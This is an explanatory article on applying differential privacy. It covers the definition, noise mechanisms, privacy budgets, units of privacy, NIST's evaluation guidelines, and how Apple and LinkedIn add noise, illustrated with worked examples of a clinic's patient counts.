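# Applying differential privacy in practice: choosing the method, the unit of privacy and the privacy budget

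## What differential privacy guarantees and what it leaves to be chosen

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person in the data behind it. Researchers first defined it in 2006, and statistical agencies and technology companies have since put it into practice. The limit applies to the procedure that produces the result, which must involve chance, usually random noise that the publisher adds to the true figure. The procedure needs enough randomness that any given result would be almost as likely if one person's data were missing.

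The older way to protect people in published data was to remove names, addresses and other identifying details. This fails because the remaining details can also identify people. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney used sex, postal code and birth date from a public voter roll to identify people, including the governor of Massachusetts, in a medical database that had no names. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST, cite the case as a reason to seek stronger protection.

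Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose an addiction clinic publishes its monthly patient count, which was 240 in October and 241 in November. Neither figure identifies anyone on its own. But an employer who notices that an employee began missing Thursday mornings in November, and who has reason to think that no other patient joined or left, can subtract one figure from the other and conclude that the employee is the new patient. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes the same attack on health-insurance statistics, in which an employer sees the number of staff in cancer treatment rise on the day a new colleague starts.

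### The definition

Let D be the clinic's records with a certain patient in them and D′ the same records without that patient. Two datasets that differ in exactly one protected unit, here one patient, are neighbouring datasets. Let M be the randomized procedure that turns records into a published figure; the technical word for it is a mechanism. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible results,

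Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

No result may be more than e^ε times as likely with the patient in the data as without. D and D′ can swap places, so the patient's presence also cannot make a result less than 1/e^ε times as likely. A smaller privacy-loss parameter ε makes the limit stricter. The factor e^ε is 1.105 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

A common relaxation adds a second parameter, δ:

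Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here δ is, roughly, a small probability that the ε bound fails. Near and Darais describe a mechanism that picks one person at random from a dataset of n people and publishes that person's whole record. It satisfies this second definition whenever δ exceeds 1/n, which for the clinic is 1/240. Publishers therefore set δ far below 1/n, often at 10⁻⁵.

"Differ in one unit" has two common readings. Neighbours can differ by adding or removing one person, or by replacing one person with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so, as Steinke shows, an ε guarantee under the first reading implies only a 2ε guarantee under the second. The choice can matter more than this factor of two. If the clinic's dataset is its patient list, replacing one patient with another never changes the list's length. The clinic could then publish exact counts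 of 240 and 241 and satisfy the definition under replacement, and the employer could still subtract one from the other. Only the add-or-remove reading protects a count of this kind, and the rest of this section uses it.

### Noise for one count

The amount of noise the clinic needs depends on the figure's sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one unit's data can change the figure. Adding or removing one patient changes the monthly count by 1, so Δ = 1.

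The Laplace mechanism adds a random number drawn from a distribution that peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with density at x proportional to e^(−|x|/b). Setting the scale b to Δ/ε gives ε-differential privacy. For a count of patients, where Δ is 1, this holds because removing one patient shifts the whole curve by 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b), or e^ε.

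The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from the normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Far out in the tails, the ratio between the two shifted curves grows without limit, so Gaussian noise can satisfy only the version of the definition with δ. The classical formula, σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, holds only for ε below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, replaced it with an exact condition that a computer can solve for σ:

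Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For the clinic's count at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the old formula asks for σ = 48 where 31 is enough. At ε = 10 it errs the other way: it gives 0.48 where the guarantee needs 0.50, and the true δ at 0.48 is more than twice the promised one.

| ε | Laplace: standard deviation | Laplace: 95% range | Gaussian (δ = 10⁻⁵): σ | Gaussian: 95% range |
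|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 | ±30 | 30.8 | ±60 |
| 1 | 1.41 | ±3.0 | 3.73 | ±7.3 |
| 10 | 0.14 | ±0.3 | 0.50 | ±1.0 |

With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, the October figure falls between 210 and 270 in 19 cases out of 20. This much noise hides any one patient well, but it would also hide a real rise of ten. At ε = 1, the range is 237 to 243. At ε = 10, rounding the noisy figure to a whole number would give the true count more than 99 times in 100, so the employer's subtraction would work almost as well as on the exact figures.

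This noise does not depend on the size of the count. An error of 3 is about 1% of a count of 240, but it is larger than the count for a village with two patients.

For a single count, the Laplace mechanism is more accurate than the Gaussian mechanism at every ε in the table. Gaussian noise is the better choice when one person can affect many figures. Suppose a patient can change each of 100 counts by 1. Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of those changes, 100, but Gaussian noise only to the square root of the sum of their squares, 10.

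### What ε means to an attacker

Suppose the employer is 50% certain that the employee is a patient, and then sees the clinic's noisy figure. Bayes' rule multiplies the employer's odds by the ratio of the figure's probability with the employee in the data to its probability without. The definition caps that ratio at e^ε, so even odds become at most e^ε to 1, a certainty of e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The last column of the table gives the same limit for an employer who starts out 10% certain.

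| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Highest certainty, starting at 50% | Highest certainty, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

These are upper limits, and they hold even for an employer who knows every other record in the dataset. A particular noisy figure may change the employer's suspicion much less, or in the wrong direction. Still, from about ε = 5 upwards, the guarantee alone no longer rules out near certainty about a yes-or-no fact.

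Statisticians express the same limit in terms of errors. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given person's data is in a dataset. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026), written at the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, treats such an attack as a hypothesis test with false alarms and misses. Under ε-differential privacy, the share of members an attacker correctly identifies is at most e^ε times the share of non-members the attacker wrongly identifies as members. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an attacker can identify at most 14% of members at ε = 1, 37% at ε = 2 and 99% at ε = 5.

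How bad a large ε is depends on what the attacker wants to know. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) gives the example of a person choosing one of 3,790 emoji. A scheme that reports the true emoji 75% of the time, and a random other one the rest of the time, has an ε of about 9.3, which looks hopeless in the table. But an attacker with no prior idea starts at odds of 1 to 3,789, and multiplying those odds by e^ε, about 11,400, brings them only to 3 to 1. An attacker who has already narrowed the choice to two emoji can become almost certain which is right. The clinic's secret also has only two possibilities, since someone either is a patient or is not.

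### Many results from the same data

The clinic publishes a count every month, and the privacy losses add up, a property called composition. The noise in each month's figure is independent, so the probabilities multiply. Ten figures at ε = 0.1 give ten factors of at most e^0.1, which multiply to at most e^1, so a patient who is in the data throughout has a total privacy loss of at most 1. Publishers fix this total in advance as a privacy budget and divide it among the analyses. If the clinic divides a budget of 1 equally among ten monthly counts, each gets ε = 0.1, which means noise with a 95% range of ±30. It can also give a larger share to the months that matter most, which leaves less for the others. If a hospital in the same town publishes its own noisy figures on the same patients, its losses add to the clinic's, even if neither publisher consulted the other.

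Steinke shows that no way of combining privacy losses improves on simple addition if the ε bound must hold without exception. But the worst case is rare. If a publisher adds Laplace noise to ten counts, each of which one patient can change by 1, the full loss arises only when all ten noise values fall on the same side of zero. The chance that all ten are positive is 1 in 1,024. Allowing a small δ lets the publisher ignore such rare outcomes and obtain a smaller bound on the total loss.

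*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) introduced zero-concentrated differential privacy, which makes this bookkeeping simple for Gaussian noise. Its single parameter, ρ, limits how far apart the distributions of results from two neighbouring datasets can be. (Formally, the Rényi divergence of order α between them may not exceed ρα for any α above 1.) Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a figure with sensitivity Δ gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), and the ρ values of successive releases add up. To convert the total to the usual terms, one picks a δ and computes ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). A total of ρ = 0.1 gives ε ≈ 1.5 at δ = 10⁻², 2.25 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 4.4 at δ = 10⁻²⁰, all of which describe the same guarantee. This formula overstates the loss. For Gaussian noise, numerical conversion gives ε ≈ 1.76 instead of 2.25 at δ = 10⁻⁵. When there are many releases, this method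 needs much less noise than adding up the ε values. To publish 100 counts within ε = 1.76, the clinic would need noise with a standard deviation of about 80 on each count with the Laplace mechanism, and about 22 with Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵.

No one can weaken a noisy figure's privacy guarantee by processing the figure further without going back to the raw records. This property, called post-processing, applies to an employer with a faster computer or a second database as well as to a clinic that rounds 237.6 to 238. It does not guarantee accuracy, however. If the clinic replaces negative figures with zero, a village with no patients will show an average of 5 patients at ε = 0.1, because the negative errors no longer balance the positive ones.

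### One visit, one day or one patient

So far each patient has counted once in each month's figure. Suppose the clinic also publishes the number of visits. In October, 200 patients came four times, 39 came eight times and one came every day, for a total of 1,143 visits. The clinic now has to decide what "one unit" is.

With event-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in one visit. The sensitivity is 1, and at ε = 1 the 95% range is ±3 on a total of more than a thousand. But the guarantee covers only the difference that a single visit makes. Under the general rule, called group privacy, a difference of k records multiplies ε by k and ρ by k². Whether the daily patient came 31 times or never is a difference of 31 records, so the bound on the odds becomes e^31, which is too large to be useful. The same rule applies to groups of people, so a family of four has a joint guarantee of 4ε when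 each person's is ε.

User-day privacy protects everything that one person did on one day. It would keep an attacker from learning whether the patient came on 14 October. It does much less to hide a habit, because someone who comes every day that month appears in 31 protected days, and the privacy losses from those days add up. User-level privacy protects all of a person's records at once, and Near and Darais recommend it as the default.

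User-level privacy needs a further step, because without a limit on visits the sensitivity has no limit either. The step is contribution bounding: the clinic counts at most k visits per patient, either the first k or a random k, and scales the noise to k. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the October total comes out like this:

| Cap on visits per patient | Visits counted | Visits lost to the cap | 95% range of the noise |
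|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 960 | 183 | ±12 |
| 8 | 1,120 | 23 | ±24 |
| 31 | 1,143 | 0 | ±93 |

A cap of 4 truncates the contributions of 40 patients and makes the total far too low. A cap of 31 loses nothing, but it raises the noise in the total to accommodate one patient. The cap of 8 gives the best figure. The clinic has to choose it from general experience or use part of its privacy budget to find it, because a cap set to match the heaviest user in the data would reveal that such a user exists. A monthly cap also protects only one month. Over a year of monthly totals at ε = 1, a regular patient's privacy loss reaches 12.

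### Who adds the noise

In the central model, everyone gives their true data to one trusted holder, such as the clinic, which adds noise to the finished figures. In the local model, each person or their device adds noise before sharing the data, so nobody needs to trust the collector. In the distributed model, several parties add the noise jointly, typically using cryptography, so that no single party sees the raw data.

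The local model builds on randomized response, an old survey technique. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* works through a version with a question about illegal drugs. Each respondent flips a coin in private and tells the truth on heads. On tails, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user then answers "yes" with probability 75% and anyone else with probability 25%, a ratio of 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Any one answer is deniable, but the surveyor can still estimate the share of drug users. If 400 of 1,000 people answer "yes", about 250 of those answers came from the second coin, which leaves about 150 "yes" answers among about 500 truthful ones, or 30%.

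This privacy makes the estimate less accurate. In a survey of 1,000 people, the coins alone give the estimated number of drug users a standard deviation of about 27. If a trusted surveyor collected true answers and added Laplace noise to the count at the same ε, the standard deviation would be about 1.3.

### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy limits what an attacker learns because a person's data is in the dataset. It does not prevent conclusions the attacker could have drawn without that data. If the clinic's figures show that most of its patients used to work at the local mine, an employer may suspect any former miner, including one who never visited the clinic. Removing any one patient's record would not have changed the finding, so under the definition it counts as legitimate knowledge about the population. De Fondeville points out that data protection laws, such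 as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, make a similar distinction, since they govern the processing of collected data.

The guarantee does not protect the records themselves. If a thief copies a clinic's patient list, the thief can read everything on it, whatever ε the clinic used for its monthly figures. The noise in those figures also does not protect any exact figures that the clinic publishes alongside them.

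The definition also leaves the clinic to choose a method (which noise to add and who adds it), a unit of privacy (a visit, a day or a patient) and a privacy budget. NIST gives advice on choosing the budget, and researchers have proposed formal methods for doing so. None of these choices means much without the others. At ε = 1, its total of visits can be accurate to within 3 if the clinic protects a single visit, but only to within 93 if it protects a patient's whole month.

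## The guidelines of the US standards institute NIST

An executive order on artificial intelligence of 30 October 2023 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) several assignments, one of which led to Special Publication 800-226, a guide to judging claims of differential privacy. NIST published the draft by Near and Darais on 11 December 2023 and took comments for six weeks. On 6 March 2025 it released the final version and withdrew the draft. Gary Howarth, a NIST scientist who edited the draft and co-authored the final text, said in NIST's announcement that the changes made the wording more precise. The rules and worked examples below come from the draft, and the advice on ε differs between the two versions.

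The NIST guidelines are intended for readers ranging from policymakers and product managers to software engineers and academics. Many of them will never write a differentially private program but have to decide whether to trust one. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify anyone in a customer's database. The customer has no standard for checking that promise, and knowing the value of ε is not enough to check it.

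### The pyramid

Near and Darais arrange the things to check in a pyramid, which they kept in the final version. The privacy-loss parameter ε is at the top, with the unit of privacy directly below it. The middle covers the algorithm and its correctness, the security of the system, and side channels, which are ways information can escape other than through the published result. The base covers access control, the assumptions about who is trustworthy, and data collection.

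Each level depends on the ones below it. If the clinic announces that its figures satisfy ε = 1, that means little unless it also says whether the guarantee covers one visit or one patient. A guarantee for a whole patient holds only if the program draws its noise correctly. No value of ε helps if a hacker or an employee steals the patient list. Only data that the clinic never collected is safe from theft, so Near and Darais warn organisations not to treat differential privacy as a justification for collecting more data.

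### Testing the unit of privacy

Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy in many ways more important than ε. An organisation that wants a weaker unit than the user level, their default, should test it against the harms it fears. For each harm, it writes down two hypotheses that an attacker would like to tell apart, works out what the dataset would look like under each, and checks whether the two datasets are neighbours under the weaker unit. If they are, ε limits what the attacker can learn about which hypothesis is true; otherwise the stated ε does not apply to that question.

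In an example from the guidelines, a coffee stand sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, and a single customer bought 610 of them. An attacker who knows what everyone else bought wants to find out whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Under event-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ by one sale, but the attacker's two hypotheses differ by at least 172 sales. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the stand would usually publish a total within 3 of the true one. The attacker subtracts the 22 drinks that other people bought and arrives at about 610. For a difference of 172 sales, the rule for groups of records gives a bound of e^172, which is too large to be useful. Event-level privacy would hide only whether the customer bought 610 drinks or 611. Under user-level privacy, changing one customer's purchases from any number to any other gives a neighbouring dataset, so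 the guarantee limits how well the attacker can tell the two hypotheses apart.

The same test shows gaps in the protection of other data. Event-level privacy for taxi records protects one trip but not the address where someone's trips end every evening. For smart electricity meter data, it protects one reading but not a pattern of heavy use, such as that of Bitcoin mining equipment.

Contribution bounding gives user-level protection only if the cap is a total, because a cap that resets every day or month allows a fresh privacy loss each time. Suppose the clinic counts at most one visit per patient per day and publishes daily totals at ε = 0.1. "This patient comes every Thursday" and "this patient never comes" differ on 52 days of the year, so the published totals can shift the odds between them by a factor of up to e^5.2, or about 181. An employer who thought the two equally likely could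 become 99% certain. A monthly cap slows this build-up but does not stop it. With a total cap of 20 visits, each protected at ε = 0.1, the loss can never exceed 2, but the clinic must leave a patient's visits out of its figures once the patient reaches the cap.

Near and Darais warn that it may be impossible to define a meaningful unit of privacy for text, images and recordings. If one person's email describes another person's illness, it is unclear whose data that is. Protecting one minute of video does little for somebody who appears in an hour of it.

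### Which ε

In the draft, Near and Darais call ε ≤ 1 a conservative setting that gives strong privacy in most cases. They note that many deployments have used values above 1 and up to 20. Experiments have shown that values near the upper end do not always protect people, though they may in some situations. Near and Darais describe how to set ε as "still an active area of research".

According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to test whether data is anonymous under European law, the final version is more cautious about the lower end of the ε range. It draws on a study that associates strong protection with ε = 0.1 and treats values below 1 as reasonable. For an attacker who starts at even odds, raising ε from 0.1 to 1 increases the highest possible certainty from 52% to 73%.

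Organisations cannot tell from either version whether a given rise in certainty is acceptable. In an example from Brännvall and colleagues, a suspicion of 1% can rise to at most 2.67% at ε = 1. That is a small change for most purposes, but an insurer that turned away applicants above a suspected risk of 2% would act on it. Brännvall and colleagues also cite a warning by Domingo-Ferrer and co-authors that machine learning and data releases usually reach acceptable accuracy only at values of ε too large for the guarantee to mean much. If that is right, many people who consult the guidelines cannot get acceptable accuracy within the conservative range. In the final version, NIST encourages organisations to assess the risk of the finished release as well, particularly for values above 1, because the guarantee is then weaker evidence that the release is safe.

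### Why δ matters when comparing claims

The same guarantee can be stated with different values of ε, depending on the choice of δ. Near and Darais give the example of ρ = 0.1, which converts to ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and to ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. The noise is the same in both cases, so a vendor could make the guarantee look stronger by choosing a large δ.

A δ of 10⁻² gives the clinic's patients no meaningful guarantee, because it exceeds 1/240 and would allow the clinic to publish a random patient's whole record. Near and Darais recommend 10⁻⁵ for most conversions. They also ask publishers to state the original parameter, here ρ, so that others can redo the conversion with their own δ.

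The value 10⁻⁵ is a convention for comparing guarantees and would be unsafe as a general design rule. In a dataset of a million people, 1/n is 10⁻⁶, so a mechanism that publishes ten random records could satisfy δ = 10⁻⁵. A mechanism with ρ = 0.1 cannot do this, because a limit on ρ rules out publishing anyone's record exactly. For such a mechanism, δ affects only how the guarantee is expressed.

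Differences in the unit are harder to deal with, because converting one unit into another requires knowing how many records each person contributed. Two products may both be advertised with ε = 2.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, even though one protects all of a taxi passenger's trips together and the other protects only single trips. Near and Darais point out that an attacker might still work out where a passenger lives when only single trips are protected.

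### Laplace or Gaussian noise

Near and Darais recommend Laplace noise for one figure or a handful. For hundreds or thousands of figures, they recommend Gaussian noise, unless the publisher needs the ε bound to hold without exception, which only Laplace noise can provide. They differ by number of figures because, if a patient can change each of k counts by 1, Laplace noise grows with k (the L1 sensitivity) and Gaussian noise with √k (the L2 sensitivity).

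| Counts one patient can change | Laplace: standard deviation per count | Gaussian (δ = 10⁻⁵): standard deviation per count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 100 | 141 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1,414 | 118 |

These figures are for a total ε of 1. The Gaussian mechanism is more accurate for about seven or more counts. The choice depends on how many of the figures one person can affect, so the rule of thumb about "many figures" can mislead. If the clinic publishes patient counts for 1,000 villages and each patient lives in one village, adding a patient changes one count by 1. Both sensitivities are then 1, and Laplace noise, with a standard deviation of 1.4, is still the better choice for the whole table.

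The choice of noise is closely tied to the choice of definition. When an organisation releases only a few statistics, Near and Darais see no reason to depart from the original ε definition. For many statistics, or for an algorithm that uses the data repeatedly, they prefer zero-concentrated, Rényi or Gaussian differential privacy. Rényi differential privacy limits the same kind of distance between distributions as the zero-concentrated variant, but at one chosen order α. Gaussian differential privacy compares an attacker's task to telling apart two normal curves whose centres lie μ standard deviations apart, where μ is the privacy parameter. All three variants allow Gaussian noise and give tighter bounds on the total privacy loss. Near and Darais advise against designing mechanisms around the (ε, δ) definition, since it allows a complete failure of privacy with probability δ. They use it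 mainly as a common format for comparing guarantees.

They make one exception. A database normally lists only the categories that occur in it, so a table of patients by village would omit villages without patients. If a village appears because one patient lives there, its presence reveals that patient. The safe procedure is to list all villages in advance and add noise to every count, including the zeros. If nobody can list the categories in advance, the clinic can add noise to the counts it has and publish only the noisy counts above a threshold. A village with one patient then has a small chance of appearing, whereas without that patient it would have none. No value of ε can bound the ratio between a small probability and zero, so δ has to cover this chance. With Laplace noise at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the threshold is about 12, and most villages with a few patients disappear from the table.

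### What noise does to small groups

Noise of a fixed size distorts small counts most. At ε = 1, a count needs to be about 30 for the noise to stay within 10% of it 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1, it needs to be about 300. Near and Darais illustrate this with counts of residents by race in one census district in Massachusetts. At ε = 1, the error range for American Indian residents, the smallest group, is larger than the group itself, and the noise could reduce its count to zero. This is virtually impossible for the larger groups.

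Fine breakdowns create small groups even when the total is large. If the clinic divides its 240 patients by sex, six age bands and five villages, it gets 60 cells with an average of 4 patients and a noise range of ±3 in each. Summing the noisy cells gives a total with an error of about ±21, compared with ±3 if the clinic adds noise directly to the total. Near and Darais advise analysing large groups, which improves accuracy. But if a statistical agency merges American Indian residents into "other", the table no longer shows them as a separate group.

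The guidelines report a similar pattern in machine learning, using classifiers trained on census data to predict whether a person lived in a single-family or a multi-family home. At every ε tested, up to 0.1, accuracy was much higher for the majority race than for all other races combined. The guidelines attribute this to the larger effect of noise on small groups. Their chart includes no classifier trained without noise, so it does not show how much of the gap would exist anyway.

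The formulas already set the noise for the most exposed person, so they don't require more noise for small groups. Howarth's remark that small groups "tend to stand out more", and that publishers may therefore need more noise to protect them, makes more sense as advice about ε. A publisher who has chosen a loose guarantee for a table full of small cells may want to tighten it by lowering ε, although this would make the figures for those groups even less accurate.

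Readers tend to distrust tables with negative or fractional counts, so publishers often round the figures and replace negative values with zero. Near and Darais warn that this can introduce a systematic error, which was larger at smaller ε in the Massachusetts data. They advise publishers to measure this error before releasing the figures.

Adding noise can still compare well with other ways of protecting people's privacy. Near and Darais compare it with subsampling, which means computing a figure from a random fraction of the records. Suppose 100 of the clinic's patients are under 30, and the clinic flips a coin for each patient to decide whom to include. Doubling the resulting count gives an estimate with a 95% range of about ±20, compared with ±3 for Laplace noise at ε = 1. If the clinic released the sampled records, it would also reveal the full records of about half its patients.

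### Exact figures beside noisy ones

Some organisations publish a few exact totals along with detailed noisy tables. Near and Darais stress that these organisations have to assess the risk of the exact totals separately. The exact totals do not undo the protection of the noisy tables. Even if exact monthly totals tell the employer that the employee joined, a noisy table by village still limits what the employer learns about where the employee lives. The bound is 2ε, because moving a patient from one village to another changes two counts.

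Readers will notice if the noisy village counts do not add up to the exact total. The clinic can adjust the counts so that they do. This is post-processing with a total that is already public, so it adds no privacy risk.

### Software and trust

Near and Darais recommend well-tested software libraries over custom code, because a program can follow the formulas and still leak private information. One cause is the way computers store numbers. For example, the usual 64-bit format cannot represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion, so a program that adds noise of 0.5 to such a number may return it unchanged. Specialists have known about such problems for more than a decade, and most libraries intended for practical use deal with them.

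Other leaks arise when analysts can write their own queries. An analyst could write one that takes a long time if a man named Joe is in the data and finishes quickly if he is not. The running time reveals whether Joe is there, however noisy the answer is. A query that divides by zero only when Joe is present reveals this through an error message. Neither attack works if the data holder specifies all queries in advance, as the US Census Bureau does for the ten-yearly census. The holder can also divide the whole privacy budget among these queries and then archive the raw data securely. A service that answers queries as they arrive must keep the raw data accessible, guess how many queries people will submit, and refuse to answer once the budget runs out.

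A guarantee in the central model is meaningless if the clinic is dishonest or careless. Near and Darais describe two models between the central model and the less accurate local one. In the shuffle model, each person adds a little noise and intermediaries mix the reports before passing them on, which works as long as the intermediaries do not collude with the collector. The distributed model uses cryptography, which in 2023 was usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation. Near and Darais acknowledge that central noise may be better than no protection even where people do not fully trust the data holder.

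### The standard it calls for

The guidelines do not set a value of ε or certify products, but Near and Darais present them as a first step towards a standard that would do both. The standard would prescribe settings or solutions for every hazard they list, and people who cannot evaluate ε or a unit of privacy could rely on a certificate to know that a system is sound. Without such a certificate, they fear "privacy theater", in which an organisation advertises a guarantee too weak to protect anyone. They suggest several levels of protection with required parameters for each, similar to NIST's three levels for online authentication methods.

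Such a standard would have to settle how to weigh analysts' need for accurate figures against the privacy of the people in the data. The guidelines leave this open, and NIST has no formula for it. "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness," Howarth said when the final version of the guidelines appeared.

Certifiers would also face a technical obstacle, because an audit can disprove a privacy guarantee but cannot prove one. An auditor can attack a system and compare the result with the promised ε. If the attack correctly identifies 40% of the people in the data while wrongly flagging 5% of those who are not, the ratio is 8, and ε must be at least ln 8, or about 2.1. A vendor who promised ε = 1 with a negligible δ has then made an error, provided the auditor ran enough trials to exclude chance. But an attack that finds nothing may simply be weak, so a certifier would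 also have to check the code and the mathematical argument behind it. Brännvall and colleagues report that the final version acknowledges this limit of audits.

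## Apple's device statistics and LinkedIn's query service: where the noise goes and when the budget renews

Apple and LinkedIn both use differential privacy to learn what large numbers of people do, but they add the noise in different places. Apple's software adds it on each phone or computer, before any data reaches the company (the local model). LinkedIn stores its members' real activity data and adds noise to the answers it gives marketers (the central model). Both companies cap the privacy loss for a limited period, a day at Apple and a month at LinkedIn, and then start counting again from zero. The total privacy loss for someone who uses an iPhone for five years therefore has no fixed limit.

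### Apple: noise on the device

When people agree to share analytics data with Apple, their devices report information such as which emoji they type and which websites drain the battery. Apple needs to know how common each emoji is, but not who typed it. *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, a paper by Apple's differential privacy team, explains how a phone can report emoji use without revealing which emoji its owner typed.

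The idea goes back to randomized response, the coin-flip survey technique, which, as Cyffers notes, dates from 1965. Apple's main method, Count Mean Sketch, adapts it from a yes-or-no question to one with 2,600 possible answers:

1. The phone picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random. Each hash function is a fixed rule that assigns every emoji to one of 1,024 positions.
2. The phone writes a row of 1,024 entries, with a 1 at the position of the emoji the person typed and 0 everywhere else.
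3. It flips each entry, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). Apple uses ε = 4 for emoji, which makes this probability 12%.
4. It sends the row and the number of the hash function to Apple.

The row that arrives contains about 120 ones, and at most one of them marks the true emoji. If the person had typed a different emoji, only two entries in the original row would have been different. Each of these changes the probability of the final row by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so together they change it by a factor of at most e^ε.

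The server then corrects for the flips. Suppose a million phones send reports and 100,000 of their owners typed a heart. The heart's position holds a 1 in about 88,000 reports from heart users and, because of the flips, in about 107,000 others, for a total of 195,000. If nobody had typed a heart, the flips alone would have produced about 119,000. The server subtracts these and divides the remaining 76,000 by 0.76, the average amount each real heart adds to the count, to get 100,000. Because 2,600 emoji share 1,024 positions, the server also corrects for emoji that land on the same position.

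Apple uses two variants of this method. A device sends 1,040 bits to report an emoji, but only 26 to report a website that drains the battery. Those 26 bits are a single noisy bit and the information needed to interpret it. By Apple's formulas, the shorter report makes the noise about 2.4 times as large at ε = 4.

The second variant finds new words, which is harder because the server has no list of words to count. There are 26¹⁰ possible ten-letter words, too many to check. The phone therefore sends a noisy report of the whole word and another of a two-letter fragment, tagged with a short code that it computes from the word. The server joins common fragments that have the same code into candidate words and estimates how often people typed each one. The two reports use ε = 2 and ε = 6, for a total of ε = 8 per new word. Apple found words such as "Despacito" and "tryna" this way.

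### Why local noise needs so many users

In the local model, even the devices of people who never typed the emoji in question add noise to its count. With n reports, the flips alone give an estimated count a standard deviation of about

√n · e^(ε/4) / (e^(ε/2) − 1).

A trusted holder of the true data could instead add Laplace noise to the whole table of emoji counts. Switching one person's emoji changes two counts by 1, so the standard deviation would be 2√2/ε, however many people took part. At ε = 4, the two models compare as follows for an emoji that one person in a thousand uses, leaving out the small errors from shared positions:

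| Reports | True count | Local: standard deviation | Central: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 43 | 0.7 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 430 | 0.7 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 4,300 | 0.7 |

The local estimate is useless with 10,000 reports, but with 100 million its error is about 4% of the count, which is good enough to rank emoji. At a stricter ε of 1, Apple would need about 22 times as many reports for the same relative error. Apple has hundreds of millions of devices, but few other organisations have enough to use the local model for anything except very common answers.

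### What Apple's software allowed

Apple announced its use of differential privacy in June 2016 without saying what ε it had chosen. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked out the value by decompiling the software, reading its configuration files, and changing settings to see how the reports changed.

They found an ε of only 1 or 2 for each report, but the software allowed several reports a day and granted a new allowance every 24 hours. For the four kinds of data Apple first announced, the permitted privacy loss was 16 a day. One of the four did not yet work on Macs, so the real maximum was 6 there and 14 on iOS 10. Unused allowance carried over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days and then typed two in each of ten languages would send all 20 reports within two days. The reports also had labels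 showing the feature and the keyboard language, with no noise added to them.

AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says* reports Apple's objection that the researchers had added up the ε values of all kinds of data as if someone could piece a person's reports together. Apple also said that it discards IP addresses, limits how long it stores data, and collects only from people who opt in. The objection has some merit, because the sums over features and over days both describe what an attacker could learn from reports known to come from the same device. But Tang and colleagues' main complaint was that Apple had disclosed neither ε nor how often the budget renewed, so people could not judge what they were agreeing to.

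Apple has since published both. Ted, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a blog post, multiplies the ε of each report by the daily limit to get a figure per user-day, a unit that Google's mobility reports also use:

| Feature | ε per report | Reports per day | ε per user-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of health data | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Emoji | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Search suggestions ("lookup hints") | 4 | 2 | 8 |
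| Websites that crash or drain the battery | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| New words | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Websites whose videos people want to play automatically | 8 | 2 | 16 |

A person who reached every limit on the same day would have a total privacy loss of up to 54. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives a loss of 4 per report for new words and automatic videos, but the paper gives 8. On either set of figures, single reports have a weaker guarantee than the ones Tang and colleagues examined, which used 1 for emoji and 2 for new words.

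### What a daily ε of 4 adds up to

Thirty daily emoji reports at ε = 4 add up to ε = 120. The factor e^120 has 53 digits, so the guarantee for the whole month is worthless. How close a real attacker could get to that limit depends on whether the attacker can link reports from the same person and whether that person's habits are steady.

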